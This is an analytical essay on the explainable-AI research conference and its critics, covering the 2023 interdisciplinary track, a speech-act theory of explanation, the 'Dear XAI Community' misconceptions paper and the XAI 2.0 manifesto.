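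There is less evidence for 2025. All 19 papers in the second volume, listed in dblp's *3rd xAI 2025*, have technical titles, but so do the volume's four sections. In the fifth volume, by contrast, most papers in the section on hybrid decision making are about people's judgements. The best paper award went to a technical paper. Its authors work on explaining models that predict quantities such as prices, and stress the need to specify exactly what an explanation should address, according to BIFOLD's *XAI 2025*.

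So research on users has a real, if modest, place at the conference, while law and philosophy are close to absent from the titles.

### The 2023 track on interdisciplinary perspectives

The organisers of the first edition also gave the subject a special track. Its chairs were Kevin Baum of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence and Timo Speith, who worked in a group for philosophy, computer science and AI at the University of Bayreuth. In the call that ISPR posted, they argued that researchers needed to consider the societal, psychological, legal and ethical requirements of explanations as well as the technical ones. The track's 11 topics included human oversight, trust, moral dilemmas and the use of explanations in critical systems.

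The section of the proceedings that matches this track has ten papers, and only about half fit the track's description. The first five deal with what people in a smart factory need from explanations, the philosophy of explaining, misconceptions in the field, human learning, and professional regulation. The other five cover technical topics such as regression and improving SHAP. The editor may have used the section for papers that did not fit elsewhere, since its full title also includes "approaches and strategies".

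Baum co-wrote the opening paper, on the smart factory. Chairs at computing conferences often submit to their own tracks, but it is unclear who handled this paper's review.

### Borrowing from the philosophy of language

The second paper in that section, Sovrano and Vitali's *Perlocution vs Illocution* (2023), is a good example of interdisciplinary work because it uses speech act theory to examine what counts as an explanation. The philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle developed this theory to describe what people do with words. When someone says "I promise to be there at 7 pm", producing the sentence is the locutionary act. Making a promise is the illocutionary act, which depends on the speaker's intention. Any effect on the listener, such as relief or doubt, is the perlocutionary act.

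The distinction gives three standards for explaining a refused loan. The locutionary standard requires only a correct statement, such as that low income reduced the score. The illocutionary standard also requires the bank to try to make the applicant understand, by answering the questions that applicants are likely to have. The perlocutionary standard is the strictest, and is met only when this particular applicant understands.

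Sovrano and Vitali sort philosophical theories of explanation in the same way. Wesley Salmon's theory, in which explanations describe causes, is locutionary. Peter Achinstein's is illocutionary because it defines an explanation as an answer someone gives to produce understanding. Theories from cognitive science, in which an explanation corrects someone's mental model, are perlocutionary. They conclude that different settings need different standards. Most XAI researchers settle for the locutionary standard, the law requires the illocutionary one, and teachers need the perlocutionary one, since a lesson that works for a physics student is useless to a three-year-old.

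This matters for evaluation because researchers need users to measure an effect on users, but not to check whether a set of rules matches a model. For the illocutionary standard, Sovrano and Vitali recommend a score called Degree of Explainability, which uses language models to assess how much a text explains.

They tested the idea on results from three earlier studies of two systems, one that predicts heart disease and one that approves credit. Each system came with a conventional explanation, an enhanced one with more information, and an interactive one that users could explore. The interactive version was the most usable, but it got the same Degree of Explainability score as the enhanced version. The researchers took this as a sign that usability and the score measure different things.

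They probably do, but the result only weakly supports the larger theory. If two versions offer much the same information, a score based on information should come out equal. The test also doesn't show which standard the law requires. Sovrano and Vitali themselves write that it is unclear whether the GDPR requires explanations tailored to the individual. If it does, the law's standard is closer to the perlocutionary one than they suggest.

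The paper draws on ideas from more than one field, but both authors work in computer science departments.

### "Dear XAI Community"

In the next paper in the volume, *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, Freiesleben and König (2023) wrote that they had become "increasingly frustrated" at workshops and conferences on explainable AI, and listed eight misconceptions. Freiesleben worked in a research cluster on machine learning in science at Tübingen, and König in the statistics department at LMU Munich.

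The most important misconception, in their view, is that an explanation method needs no purpose. They describe a typical paper that presents some mathematics, shows an attractive picture and beats rival methods on a benchmark its authors invented. It leaves out who would use the method and for what.

No single explanation method can be the best for everyone, because people want explanations for conflicting purposes. A counterfactual explanation tells people what would have had to be different for them to get another result. "If you were younger" is useless to a loan applicant who wants to qualify next year and needs to know what they can change, but it is exactly what the same applicant needs if they suspect age discrimination.

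The lack of a purpose also undermines benchmarks. In ordinary machine learning, researchers can compare a prediction with the right answer, but there is usually no agreed right explanation to compare with. Freiesleben and König would choose the purpose first and then measure how well a method serves it, for example by testing whether a debugging method helps developers find bugs.

They also object to judging explanations by how intuitive they look. People tend to trust a model if a heatmap highlights the parts of a photograph that a person would look at, even if the model used something else. They also criticise the belief that neural networks happen to learn human concepts. Researchers may find a unit in a bird classifier that responds to wings, yet disabling it may barely change the predictions. Many explanation methods probe a model with inputs unlike anything in its training data, such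 as a 20-year-old applicant with 30 years of employment. The model's outputs for such inputs reveal little about how it treats real applicants.

The field's critics hold two of the eight misconceptions as much as its enthusiasts do. Freiesleben and König deny that every paper needs a study with people, because deciding what counts as an explanation is a conceptual question. They also deny that a method such as SHAP is wrong just because someone can trick it, since any simple description of a complex model leaves something out.

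The criticisms are convincing as advice, but it's hard to tell how much of the field they apply to, because the authors chose not to single out individual papers and did not count how often each mistake occurs. They also say that high-quality work exists.

Their remarks on interdisciplinarity are useful for judging the conference. They divide the field's questions into conceptual, technical, psychological, and social and ethical ones, and argue that no discipline can answer them all. But they accept a paper about a faster algorithm, as long as its authors recognise how the questions are connected. By this standard, a mostly technical programme is acceptable unless its contributors ignore the non-technical questions, which can't be determined by counting titles.

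### The manifesto

There seems to be no point-by-point reply to Freiesleben and König. The closest is *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0*, a manifesto in the journal *Information Fusion*, in which Longo, Brcic and 17 others (2024) called Freiesleben and König's paper a "recent, notable example" of growing concern about the field.

In a preprint posted in October 2023, Longo, Brcic and colleagues (2023) agreed with Freiesleben and König that explainability alone does not make AI trustworthy. However, they wanted measures of explanation quality that apply across studies and contexts, whereas Freiesleben and König would choose the measure to fit the purpose. They were also more hopeful about explanations based on human concepts and put more weight on user studies, citing a survey in which only 36 of 127 works on counterfactual explanations had involved human evaluation.

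The published manifesto has 28 open problems in nine categories, one more problem than the preprint. The table gives the preprint's categories and the 2025 sections that deal most directly with each.

| Category | Typical problem | Related sections in 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New types of AI | Explaining large language models | Generative AI; concept-based XAI |
| Current methods | Explanations that change after tiny changes in the input | Feature importance; new post-hoc and ante-hoc approaches |
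| Evaluation | No standard measures | Benchmarking and evaluation measures |
| Use of concepts | No agreed meaning of "explainability" or "understanding" | None |
| Many dimensions of explainability | Obstacles to interdisciplinary work | None |
| Human-centred explanations | Explanations that people can understand and act on | Two human-centred sections; counterfactuals |
| Adjusting explanations | Different needs of doctors, regulators and loan applicants | Healthcare; finance and legal frameworks |
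| Negative effects | Persuasive explanations of wrong advice | None |
| Impact on society | Power imbalance between companies and individuals | Privacy and fairness, in part |

Three categories have no section of their own, including the two most concerned with concepts and cooperation between fields. Individual papers may still have covered them.

Longo and his co-authors wrote that such cooperation is difficult because researchers can barely keep up with publications in their own field, let alone another, and because different disciplines use the same terms differently. They proposed a shared platform with a common glossary, grants for joint projects, and conferences for interdisciplinary work. That passage does not mention the conference Longo had founded.

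The manifesto's 19 authors were a less varied group than its title might suggest. Two, Andrés Páez and Timo Speith, listed a philosophy department, and one, Gianclaudio Malgieri of Leiden, listed a centre for law. Most of the others worked in computing or related fields. Nobody listed a psychology department, although the authors wrote that they had brought in experts from psychology. The journal gave the manifesto its 2025 best paper award, and University of Milano-Bicocca's *Information Fusion 2025 Best Paper Award* reports more than 500 citations. Leiden University's *eLaw co-authors award-winning article on Explainable AI 2.0* (2025) describes the manifesto's main message as "socio-technical": explanations have to make sense to real audiences and support accountability.

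The documented link between the manifesto and the conference is the people involved in both. Speith chaired the conference's interdisciplinary track three months before the preprint appeared, and Riccardo Guidotti, another co-author, later edited the 2025 proceedings. Federico Cabitza and Wojciech Samek published papers at the conference. There is no sign that the conference commissioned or adopted the manifesto.

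It is therefore hard to attribute the later programmes to the manifesto. Generative AI, which has its own section, is the clearest new subject, since none of the 145 topics in the 2023 call mentioned it or large language models. But ChatGPT had come out in November 2022, and the 2023 proceedings included two papers on GPT models, so the organisers would probably have added the subject without the manifesto.

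The 2026 special sessions raise the same difficulty. The manifesto noted that researchers had built concept-based explanations mostly for single predictions and neglected systems that learn to take a series of actions. The hosts of Asadi's session on such systems invited explanations of whole plans as well as individual decisions, and studies of users' trust over long interactions. But several papers on these systems had appeared in 2023, before the manifesto. The healthcare session fits the manifesto's call to adapt explanations to particular fields, but health had been on the programme from the start. Too few of the 18 session titles are readily available to tell whether any session dealt mainly with law or philosophy.

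Criticism of the field has continued. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) lists two conceptual confusions and five false assumptions behind current research, and calls for a new paradigm instead of better methods.
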